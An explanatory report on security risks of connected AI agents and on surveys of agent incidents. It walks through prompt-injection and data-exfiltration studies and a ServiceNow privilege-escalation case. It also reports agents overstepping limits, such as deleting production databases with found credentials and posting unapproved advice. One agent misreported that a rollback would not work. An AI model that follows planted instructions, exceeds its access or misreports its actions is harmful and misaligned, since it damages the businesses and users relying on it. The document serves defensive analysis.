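Agents inside different SaaS products can also call one another. For example, an agent in the sales database might query an agent in the accounting product to check whether a customer has paid. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for these exchanges, which Google launched in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. Each agent publishes a description of what it can do, and other agents send it tasks. Unlike MCP, which connects agents to tools, A2A connects them to other agents, which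 may belong to another company.

Some agents create other agents. A coding agent, for example, can split a large job among several worker agents and combine their results. Somebody has to decide how much of the first agent's access the workers receive, and make sure that access ends when they finish.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes deliberate coordination between companies' agents as rare in mid-2026, with coding tools as the main exception. Some customer service systems pass a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent is active at a time. These findings come from conversations with selected companies, so they are a rough guide. Agents that nobody has connected can also affect each other, for example when two employees' agents work on the same document, calendar or code.

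### An example with three agents

Suppose a sales team wants a briefing before each customer call. One agent searches the web for news about the customer, another reads the customer's record, and a third emails the briefing. An orchestrator passes text between them. The company has limited each agent's access, and only employees can write in the customer records.

| | Reads outsiders' text | Reads private data | Can send data out |
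|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent | Yes | No | Yes, in search terms and page requests |
| Records agent | No | Yes | No |
| Mail agent | No | No | Yes |
| The connected system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The connected system has all three ingredients for data theft (private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out), but no single agent does, so a reviewer who checked the agents one by one could approve them all. If a web page contains planted instructions, the web agent may repeat them in its summary. The orchestrator may then ask the other two agents to fetch and send data that the employee never asked for, and all three agents would still be within their own permissions.

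The company could restrict the mail agent to colleagues' addresses, but customer data could still leave through the web agent's searches. The orchestrator would also have to keep that data out of its requests to the web agent. The need for either restriction isn't obvious from one agent's settings.

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system, made up of an orchestrator, an agent that queried a staff database and an agent that sent email. Only privileged users' requests could reach the private part of the database, which held social security numbers. The researchers planted text in the public part. When a privileged user then asked an ordinary question, the system sometimes emailed the numbers to an outside address. The access control allowed the query because the user was privileged.

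Four of the five models leaked data at least once. GPT-4.1-mini leaked it in roughly one in nine to one in four runs, depending on the set-up, and o4-mini leaked it once in 3,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the data. All five models date from 2025.

The same experiment gives only weak evidence that adding agents makes leaks more likely. Three models leaked more often in the full system than when the database agent worked alone, but o4-mini leaked less often. The attacker's goal also differed between the two setups. The lone database agent could not send email, so the attacker tried to get it to copy the private data into the public table instead.

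Sometimes information becomes sensitive only when agents combine it. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that each hold half of an access code. In the paper's main test, a check on each piece separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, or 86%. A check on the combined pieces let through none, and both methods allowed the same number of permitted actions. The researchers had chosen pieces that would pass the separate check, so the 86% doesn't show how often this happens in practice. When models wrote the messages themselves, the system reassembled forbidden information in only 3 of 60 cases.

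### Trust in messages from other agents

A specialist agent usually has no contact with the employee. It receives a message from the orchestrator and treats it as the user's request. A stranger's text can therefore become an instruction just because one agent included it in a message to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this "boundary laundering" in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*.

Their demonstration used CaMeL, a defence that fixes an agent's possible actions before the agent reads any outside text. An orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent all had this protection and ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. Because the database contained planted text, the notification agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent had followed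 their plans exactly. But the orchestrator's message to the notification agent included the summary, and the notification agent read the planted text in it as part of its own instructions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that running CaMeL on each agent cannot rule this out in general. If a system has at least two agents and one source of untrusted text, there is at least one request for which that text can change an agent's plan. The proof covers systems in which each agent takes instructions from only one other, and it assumes that users can ask for any sequence of the available tools. It doesn't show how many real requests are vulnerable in this way.

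The first research on this problem used much older models. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested three open-source frameworks with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models. A malicious web page got the systems to run harmful code in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged across models. The orchestrators relied on false status reports from the agents that opened the page.

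When the researchers asked for the harmful code directly, systems running on GPT-4o never ran it, but after reading the malicious page they ran it in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the design. In some runs, the system ran the code even though one agent had refused or recognised the danger. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they apply to systems with an agent for running code, which many business systems don't need.

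*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), often cited for a similar result, reports that every model tested carried out a harmful request when another agent made it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the study's figure as 82.4%, perhaps from a different version of the paper. Both figures appear to be shares of models that complied, so neither measures how often a given attack would work.

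In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) ran 14 types of attack against a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. They tried each type 50 times and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role.

| Where the attack entered | Types of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own input | 3 | 19% |
| Documents and other tool results | 4 | 43% |
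| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination of the work | 3 | 28% |

Four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one type of attack, despite instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Messages from other agents were less effective than planted documents in this test, so the results don't support the idea that agents always trust each other more than outside text. But an attack can also start in a document and then spread through messages.

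The attack success rates are probably too high for a typical model, and even more so for a current one. The test used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024, and Paul and Nandy reported the highest success rate among the three for each attack. They also revised attacks that failed in early rounds. They report that four defences cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the category results with those defences in their table average about 3.2%.

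### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models do much better. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a public set of prompt injection tests, for an orchestrator with two to four specialists, and made 949 attempts against each model. The results below are for systems without CaMeL.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
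| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |

The last column helps interpret the others. Flash Lite failed most ordinary tasks, so it may have resisted attacks partly because it was not capable enough to carry them out. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised that it was in a security test. GPT-5.5's result is the most convincing because it completed the most work and followed none of the planted instructions. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers warn that an attacker who adapts might still succeed.

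A system's resistance also depends on which model runs each agent. Naik and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, their most resistant model, as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini, their most vulnerable, for the specialist agents. In this setup, data leaked about once every 6 to 16 runs. The weaker model had reworded the planted text in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator received little sign of an attack. A company that uses a cheap model to read incoming text and an expensive one to make decisions could have the same problem.

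Models also differ in how well they notice that another agent is unreliable. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent made decisions based on reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody had told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could compare the reports. In one route-choosing task, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The lies contained false facts rather than instructions, so a model that resisted every prompt injection could still be misled.

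### Authority that grows along the chain

An orchestrator with no connectors of its own can still be powerful, because it can request any action its specialist agents can perform. According to Reid and colleagues, agents tend to treat requests from other agents as already authorised. An agent with few permissions can then get one with more permissions to act for it, which is a form of the confused deputy problem.

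AppOmni, which sells security for SaaS products, showed how handing work between agents can expose restricted data in Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's software. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello planted text in a support ticket, using an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. When an administrator later asked an agent to deal with that ticket, the agent brought in a more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's. In other tests, the agents gave a user administrator rights and emailed the contents of records to an outside address.

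By default, ServiceNow's Now Assist put agents on the same channel into one team and let them find each other, so a company could connect a harmless agent to a powerful one without realising it. The agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello agreed that it was not a bug in the AI, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" (The Hacker News, 2025). Customers can prevent the attack by requiring approval for powerful actions, and limit the damage by putting agents in separate teams.

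ServiceNow is right that its customers control these settings, but a safer default would have protected those who never read the documentation. AppOmni described its own tests and named no victim. It also had a commercial interest, because that same month it announced a product that protects Now Assist agents (AppOmni, 2025).

Better judgement by models would reduce this problem but probably not remove it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of how agents handle authorisation in companies, found that once leading models had looked at the state of the system, they almost never took a serious action without verifying it. A more common failure was reading records before finding the rule on whether they were allowed to. In a chain of agents, one unnecessary read can put private data into a message that several other agents receive.

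### Errors that spread

An ordinary mistake can spread the way a planted instruction can. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Nothing in the chatbot's message is false, and an employee who saw only the booking agent's work might not notice anything wrong.

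Agents often fail to catch mistakes made by earlier agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a system in which one agent planned the work, another carried it out and a third criticised it. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the other agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

A second agent checking the work helps less if it runs on the same model as the first, because it may make the same mistake. When Anthropic had 30 identical agents build a game together, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their code branches. The clash did little harm, but identical agents could also make the same wrong assumption about a customer's contract.

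Dividing information among agents can cause errors too. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make a choice, such as whom to hire, and split the decisive facts among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The groups tended to rely on the facts every member already had, as human groups often do.

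An attacker can use the links between agents to spread harmful instructions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which one manipulated image spread from a single agent to more than a million simulated agents. Each affected agent passed the image on in its normal messages, so the attacker did not need access to the channels between them.

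### Records that don't show who asked

If the sales briefing in the example above led to a leak, the mail system would record that the mail agent sent a message, and the customer database would record that the records agent opened a file. Neither log would show that a web page had prompted these actions, because the only evidence would be in the text passed between the agents.

An investigator would need those messages and an identifier that links all the steps to the original request. Reid and colleagues suggest also recording how each agent interpreted what it received, to show where an agent made an assumption. A company can keep these records for its own agents. When an agent in another firm's product takes part, that firm holds some of the records and may not want to share them.

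Keeping all the messages may still not be enough to identify a protected record whose pieces are spread across agents. Zhang and colleagues varied how many agents contributed to a protected record. Adding agents that held none of the protected information made no difference. When the researchers spread the record across as many agents as possible, their system failed to connect the pieces to the record in 19 of 168 cases, although every piece was still there.

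### When separate agents reduce the risk

Splitting work among agents can also make a company safer. Companies have long divided duties among employees so that, for instance, nobody can both request and approve a payment. Similarly, an agent that reads strangers' messages is less dangerous if it has no other access. If planted text misleads it, the attacker still has to get past another agent.

The evidence partly supports this. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, protecting each agent separately with CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. It also blocked the attack by Naik and colleagues in all five trials. Boundary laundering caused every attack that still succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues then added a separate channel for data, so that text from outside could not become part of an agent's instructions, and no attack succeeded against any of the five models.

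With this protection, the agents completed fewer tasks. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest models.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) found that using a separate model call for each agent made attacks less successful but did not stop them. The test involved robots, so the effect may be a different size in business software.

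Separation works only if the connected systems enforce each agent's narrow access, since an agent may not follow an instruction to stay within it. The agents also have to pass each other only data in a strict, fixed format. In the sales example, the web agent could return a date, a share price and one of five news categories. A malicious page could still make those values wrong, but could hardly use them to give instructions. If the format also includes a field for free-text notes, an outsider's instructions can pass through that field.

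The orchestrator must also avoid giving agents more information than they need, and current models are often poor at this. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on deciding what to tell each agent in a system. On average, the models passed 17.2% of the tests and made 2.2 disclosures per scenario to agents that did not need the information. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 62.0% and made about 0.5 such disclosures per scenario. These disclosures stayed inside the system, but each one gives another agent something it could leak. If the task is predictable enough, ordinary software can avoid this by selecting which fields to pass on.

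Strict formats suit routine work such as processing claims or checking invoices. They suit the sales briefing less well, because the team wants a readable summary of the news, which is free text. If the company allows free text, it is safest to treat the three agents as one agent with their combined access. The company could then require an employee to approve each email, or it could have the part about the customer's account written without the web agent's text.

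## What damage have connected agents done with no attacker involved?

An agent can lose or expose a company's data while doing an ordinary job for an employee, even if no outsider has planted text for it to read. Usually the agent has more access than the job needs, misjudges the situation and takes a drastic step. If nobody can undo that step, a small mistake causes a serious loss.

One common mistake is for an agent to misjudge which environment it is working in. Software companies run a production environment, which their customers use, and keep separate copies for testing, often called staging. A database deleted in staging may take a developer an afternoon to fix, but the same command in production can stop the business from operating.

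OpenAI warns in its safety documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, that a simple but vague request such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that destroy data. Its Codex models were also more likely to attempt such commands when a user edited files while the agent was working. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

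### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that provides software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine task in staging when it found that a credential did not match.

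The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. To do so, it used an API token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The volume held production data. Railway deleted the volume and its backups without asking for confirmation.

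The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars that the rental companies no longer had a record of. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026), in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology*, puts the outage at more than 30 hours.

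Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users already had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

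Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane says that every token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's set-up screens did not make the choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. A token for managing the live site's domains would probably have needed access to production, and Railway's project tokens limit where they can be used but not which actions they allow.

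News coverage emphasized the agent's "confession", in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action can give a plausible but false explanation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution for this reason. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, another coding company, deleted a customer's database and then wrongly told the customer that a rollback would not work, according to Fortune (2025). In the PocketOS case, Railway confirms the deletion and the token's full access, so the main facts don't depend on the confession.

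The agent sent the deletion request directly to Railway with the key it had found, without using a connector, although Railway has an MCP server. An agent that can read files and run commands can use any key left on the machine, so it may be able to reach more than a company's list of approved connectors shows. Abdelwahab recommends the MCP server, which leaves no token on the machine and lets users choose which projects to share. An agent can still pick the wrong tool from the server's fixed set, however, so he goes too far in claiming that this set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

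### DataTalks.Club

Two months earlier, the engineer Alexey Grigorev had lost the production systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The systems ran on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. Grigorev managed them with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems and keeps a list of those it controls.

Grigorev put a new website in the same Terraform set-up as the course platform to save $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code had advised keeping the two apart. Grigorev had also just changed computers and left Terraform's list of existing resources on the old one, so Terraform began creating duplicates.

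Grigorev asked the agent to delete the duplicates and gave it the old files for comparison. Without Grigorev noticing, the agent replaced the current list with the old one, which described the real course platform. It then said it would use Terraform to finish the clean-up. This sounded sensible, so Grigorev let it continue, and Terraform removed everything on the list. The deletion wiped out two and a half years of coursework and the automatic backups. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion.

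Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the set-up mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev accepts the blame and has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. This puts slightly too little blame on the agent, which swapped the lists, but the website and the course platform would have stayed separate if Grigorev had followed the agent's first piece of advice.

### Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, AWS had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, February 2026). Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them.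 The engineers normally would have needed a second person's approval, but they had not obtained it.

Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company also says that only one of its two regions in mainland China was affected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon now requires a colleague to review access to production.

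The two accounts are compatible. The engineer's permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but Amazon's statement doesn't explain why Kiro did so. Amazon has a reason to blame the permissions because it sells Kiro, and the Financial Times relies on unnamed sources.

The newspaper also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it had told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. The disagreement therefore seems to be about what the second event affected, not whether it happened.

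### Meta

In March 2026 an agent at Meta contributed to a data exposure by giving bad advice. An engineer had asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent also posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that for almost two hours, Meta employees could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

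The agent's own access was modest, since it only posted on a forum. The engineer had not approved the post, and nobody tested the advice before acting on it. Meta has closed the exposure and says that "no user data was mishandled", but an outsider would need Meta's access records to confirm this. Unlike the deletion of a database that has a backup, an exposure can't be reversed once somebody has read the data.

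Meta's spokesperson argued that a person could have posted the same wrong answer, and that the employee who followed it knew it came from a bot and could have checked it. The Verge countered that a person might have tested the answer before sharing it. Both points are fair. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer who asked, that engineer might have caught the mistake or passed it on.

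Amazon says that only one of several recent outages in its retail business involved AI, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. However, Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference was removed before the meeting to discuss them. It is unclear whether the removal corrected an error or hid a finding. Making an agent read-only would not prevent harm from inaccurate advice, because an employee makes the change.

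### Could a person or a script have done the same?

| Case | A person with the same access | An ordinary script with the same access | What the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes, but the dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo it | Only if someone had written it to delete volumes | To delete the volume, using a key meant for another job |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes, by loading the old list | Yes, if it removed systems automatically and had the old list | To load the old list and remove everything on it |
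| AWS | Yes, according to Amazon | Yes, if someone had written it to rebuild the environment | To delete and recreate the environment, according to the Financial Times |
| Meta | Yes, by posting the same answer | Unlikely, though a simple help bot could quote an outdated page | To post the answer without approval |

As the companies point out, a person could have caused any of the four incidents, but agents may still make such incidents more likely. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but gave no figures. A useful comparison would be the rate of damaging errors per thousand changes for agents and for people doing similar work.

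Abdelwahab notes that Railway's system would have responded to a script the same way it responded to the agent. But a script written to manage domains could have used the PocketOS token for years without deleting anything. An agent chooses its own actions, so the company has to consider everything the token allows.

The PocketOS deletion was a single request, which Railway would presumably have carried out just as fast for a person, so the much-quoted nine seconds had little to do with the agent's autonomy. That autonomy mattered earlier, when the agent decided to delete something and searched for a key.

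Abdelwahab also argues that agents often keep going after a mistake, when a person would stop and ask for help. This is plausible, but he offers no figures, and engineers mix up staging and production too. Some agent errors are also ordinary programming errors. In summer 2026, according to The Decoder, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when it had full access to their machines. The model had tried to change the setting for a temporary folder and wiped the user's home folder instead, a kind of bug that people have written into scripts for decades.

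Experienced users run into these problems too. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents deleted shared branches of code, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a production database. It attributes each case to an "overeager" model that took initiative the user had not intended. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such incidents happen. Asking for approval might not have prevented them, because users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests. Similar reports have continued, including Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

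### Accidents and attacks

Accidents belong in a security report because security teams protect data against loss, exposure and unwanted changes, whatever the cause. PocketOS's customers would have had the same trouble serving their renters if a criminal had deleted the records. The same weakness can also allow both accidents and attacks, since a thief who found the PocketOS token could have deleted the same volume. The AWS interruption is a more marginal case because it made a cost-reporting service unavailable, but neither Amazon nor the Financial Times reports that anyone lost or exposed data.

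Accidents and attacks need separate counts, however. Willison treats accidental damage and prompt injection as two problems, and worries more about the second. A model that ignored every planted instruction could still mistake a production system for a staging one. The two can also rise and fall for different reasons, because attackers look for valuable data and change their methods when they fail, while accidents happen wherever people use agents. If a company went from 10 accidents and 4 attacks one year to 18 accidents and 1 attack the next, its total would rise from 14 to 19 even though attacks had fallen by three quarters.

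Accidents are also easier to notice than thefts, because a missing database stops a business within minutes, while a careful thief leaves everything working. Public reports therefore probably cover a larger share of destructive accidents than of thefts. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data security company Cyera, counts 344 cases, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. It also describes some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, although Crane had announced its recovery a month earlier. A survey that asks whether an agent has acted outside its scope can count both accidents and attacks.

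Telling an accident from an attack requires a record of what the agent had read, which companies may not keep. In the PocketOS deletion, Railway would have received the same request if planted text had prompted the agent. An accident can also help an attacker later, for example if an agent copies a token to a place where an intruder finds it. An incident report should then record the agent's mistake and the intruder's theft separately, because preventing the mistake would take a better-behaved agent or narrower access, while cancelling the token in time could have prevented the theft.

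## What do surveys of agent-related incidents report, and why do they disagree?

Security companies have paid for many surveys on how often AI agents cause trouble. The share of companies reporting trouble ranges from about one in five to almost all, mainly because the surveys count different things. Some count only security incidents, while others also count near misses, suspicions or problems that had nothing to do with an agent.

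The Cloud Security Alliance ran two of the surveys, one for Zenity (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026) and one for Token Security (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran a third for Cequence Security (Mascellino, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 2026). Gravitee, AvePoint (2026) and Vorlon (Security Boulevard, *Vorlon Survey*) each hired a research firm too. All six sponsors sell software for protecting or managing AI agents and the data they use.

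So does NeuralTrust, which published *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026). The exception is VentureBeat, a news site that published its own poll, *The agent security gap*.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | August to September 2025 | 164 security and data leaders | "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?" | 19.5% |
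| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Opinion Matters for Gravitee | December 2025 | 750 technology executives in the US and UK | "Experienced or suspected an AI agent-related security or data privacy incident" within a year | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
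| Censuswide for Vorlon | January to February 2026 | 500 US security chiefs | Any SaaS or AI security incident in 2025 | 99.4% |
| The same | The same | The same | Suspicious activity by an AI agent in 2025 | 30.4% |
| VentureBeat | June 2026 | 107 people at organizations with more than 100 employees | A confirmed agent security incident or a near miss | 54% |
| Osterman Research for AvePoint | Published June 2026 | 750 managers and executives | An agent-related "incident" or "breach" in the past year | 88.4% |
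| EMA for Cequence | Published August 2026 | 202 IT and security decision-makers | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorized access | 65% |

The NeuralTrust and Gravitee rows quote the survey questions. The other rows follow the publishers' descriptions of their results.

### What each percentage counts

All but three of the 500 security chiefs in Vorlon's survey (99.4%) reported at least one incident in 2025, but the survey counted any incident involving SaaS or AI. A company with no agents could therefore be part of the 99.4% because an employee typed a password into a fake login page for a SaaS product.

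Vorlon's figure for agents is less than a third as high. Security Boulevard gives it as one in three companies, and Huang (2026), in *The Agentic Ecosystem Security Gap*, gives the more exact 30.4%. Huang describes what these companies experienced as "suspicious AI agent activity", some of which may have been harmless. The article, which Vorlon sponsored, also says that every organization "was breached". That overlooks the three exceptions and treats every incident as a breach.

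EMA's 65% is the sum of two answers. According to TechInformed, 29% of respondents said that an agent's out-of-scope action had a measurable impact on their organization, and 36% said that somebody caught the action before it had a material impact. Just over a third knew of no such action, and 1% were unsure. Together, the four answers cover all 202 organizations, so about 59 reported an impact and about 72 reported a near miss. Treating the 29% as a share of the 65% would wrongly reduce it to 19% of the sample.

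VentureBeat's 54% also combines two groups, the 18% with a confirmed incident and the 36% with a near miss. A survey by FusionAuth, which sells login software, also separates confirmed incidents from near misses, according to *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*.

| Survey | Confirmed incident or measurable impact | Near miss only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | 18% | 36% | 54% |
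| EMA for Cequence | 29% | 36% | 65% |
| FusionAuth | 65% | 23% | 88% |

Three surveys report a figure of 65%, but each measures something different. Token Security's figure is the share with an agent-related incident, EMA's includes near misses, and FusionAuth's is the share with a confirmed "AI identity-related" incident. FusionAuth's category may also include login problems that didn't involve an agent.

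Adding near misses to confirmed incidents can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. If a company stops an agent from emailing a customer list to the wrong address, the near miss shows both a problem and a working control. A company with no monitoring would report nothing, even if its agent made the same mistake.

The Token Security survey has a different problem: its figures on harm are easy to misread. The Alliance reports that 65% of respondents had an incident and that, "as a result", 61% reported data exposure. The 61% must refer only to companies that had an incident, because the Alliance also says that no respondent reported zero business impact, and companies without an incident could hardly have reported an impact. The share of all respondents that reported data exposure is then 0.65 × 0.61 = 0.40, or about 166 of the 418. The same calculation gives about 28% for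 operational disruption and 23% for financial losses.

None of the roughly 270 Token respondents with an incident reported one without consequences. This is also odd, since EMA found more near misses than events with an impact. Token's respondents may have used "incident" only for events that did damage. Or the questionnaire may not have offered "no impact" as an answer, in which case some respondents had to choose a consequence that didn't apply.

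AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) uses "incident" and "breach" for the same 88.4% figure. It reports that agents had improperly exposed or kept sensitive data at 50.1% of organizations and had taken unauthorized actions at 34.1%. Its list of "breach types" also includes unauthorized or shadow AI identities, at 30.1%, and insufficient logging, at 7.1%. Few people would call it a breach when an employee sets up an agent without approval, or when a company's logs are too thin for an investigation.

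In AvePoint's survey, 49.6% of respondents also reported that malicious or untrusted input had manipulated an agent. This category includes "unverified external data", so an agent that copied a wrong price from an outdated web page might qualify. Some respondents may have counted their own security tests too. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that outsiders attacked half of all companies through prompt injection, and the published disclosures of such flaws name almost no victims.

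### The size of Gravitee's sample

Articles about Gravitee's survey give two sample sizes, 750 and 919. Claw Times attributes the 88% figure to 919 executives and practitioners, and its headline credits VentureBeat with the survey.

The 88% figure almost certainly comes from a sample of 750 people. Gravitee describes its research as a survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) quotes the question and attributes the result to the same survey. Opinion Matters questioned 500 people in the US and 250 in the UK, all at companies with at least 250 employees. The 919 respondents were a separate, more technical sample that Gravitee used in the same report, according to Shadow AI Watch.

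The 88% includes companies that only suspected an incident, which matters more than the sample size, and Gravitee's announcements don't give the number of such companies. In March, Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) left out the word "suspected" and stated that more than 90% of healthcare organizations "have experienced" an incident. The figures came from the same December survey, so the suspicions had not been confirmed in the meantime.

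### Why the two Alliance surveys differ

The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys found incidents at 47% and 65% of organizations, even though they should be the easiest to compare. The Alliance ran both online, a few months apart, among IT and security professionals.

If both samples were random, each result would have a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is 1.96 times the standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies from one random sample to the next. The standard error is √(0.47 × 0.53 / 445), or about 2.4 points, for 47% of 445 people, and √(0.65 × 0.35 / 418), or about 2.3 points, for 65% of 418 people.

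The 18-point gap between the two results is more than five times its standard error, which is √(2.37² + 2.33²), or about 3.3 points. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a million pairs of surveys.

The Alliance doesn't describe either group as a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger than these margins suggest. Still, based on the calculation, chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The remaining explanations are differences in the wording of the questions, the choice of respondents and the timing.

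Timing probably explains only part of the gap. Both surveys asked about the past year, and those periods overlap by eight to ten months. For timing to explain the whole gap, about a third of the companies with no incident in the first survey would have had to have an incident within the next two to four months. That is possible when companies are adopting agents quickly, but it would be a very sudden change.

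Differences in wording could easily explain more of the disagreement. The Alliance describes the Zenity result as a "security incident involving an AI agent" and the Token result as "AI agent-related incidents", without the word "security". If the questionnaires differed in the same way, an agent that crashed a billing process would clearly count in the Token survey, but some respondents would have left it out of the Zenity one. Operational disruption was a common consequence of the incidents reported in the Token survey.

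The two groups may also have differed in how many companies used agents. If 65% of companies with agents had an incident, a survey in which 72% of companies had agents would find incidents at 47% of all the companies surveyed. The Alliance's releases describe both samples as people from organizations "of various sizes and locations", which doesn't show whether agent use differed between them.

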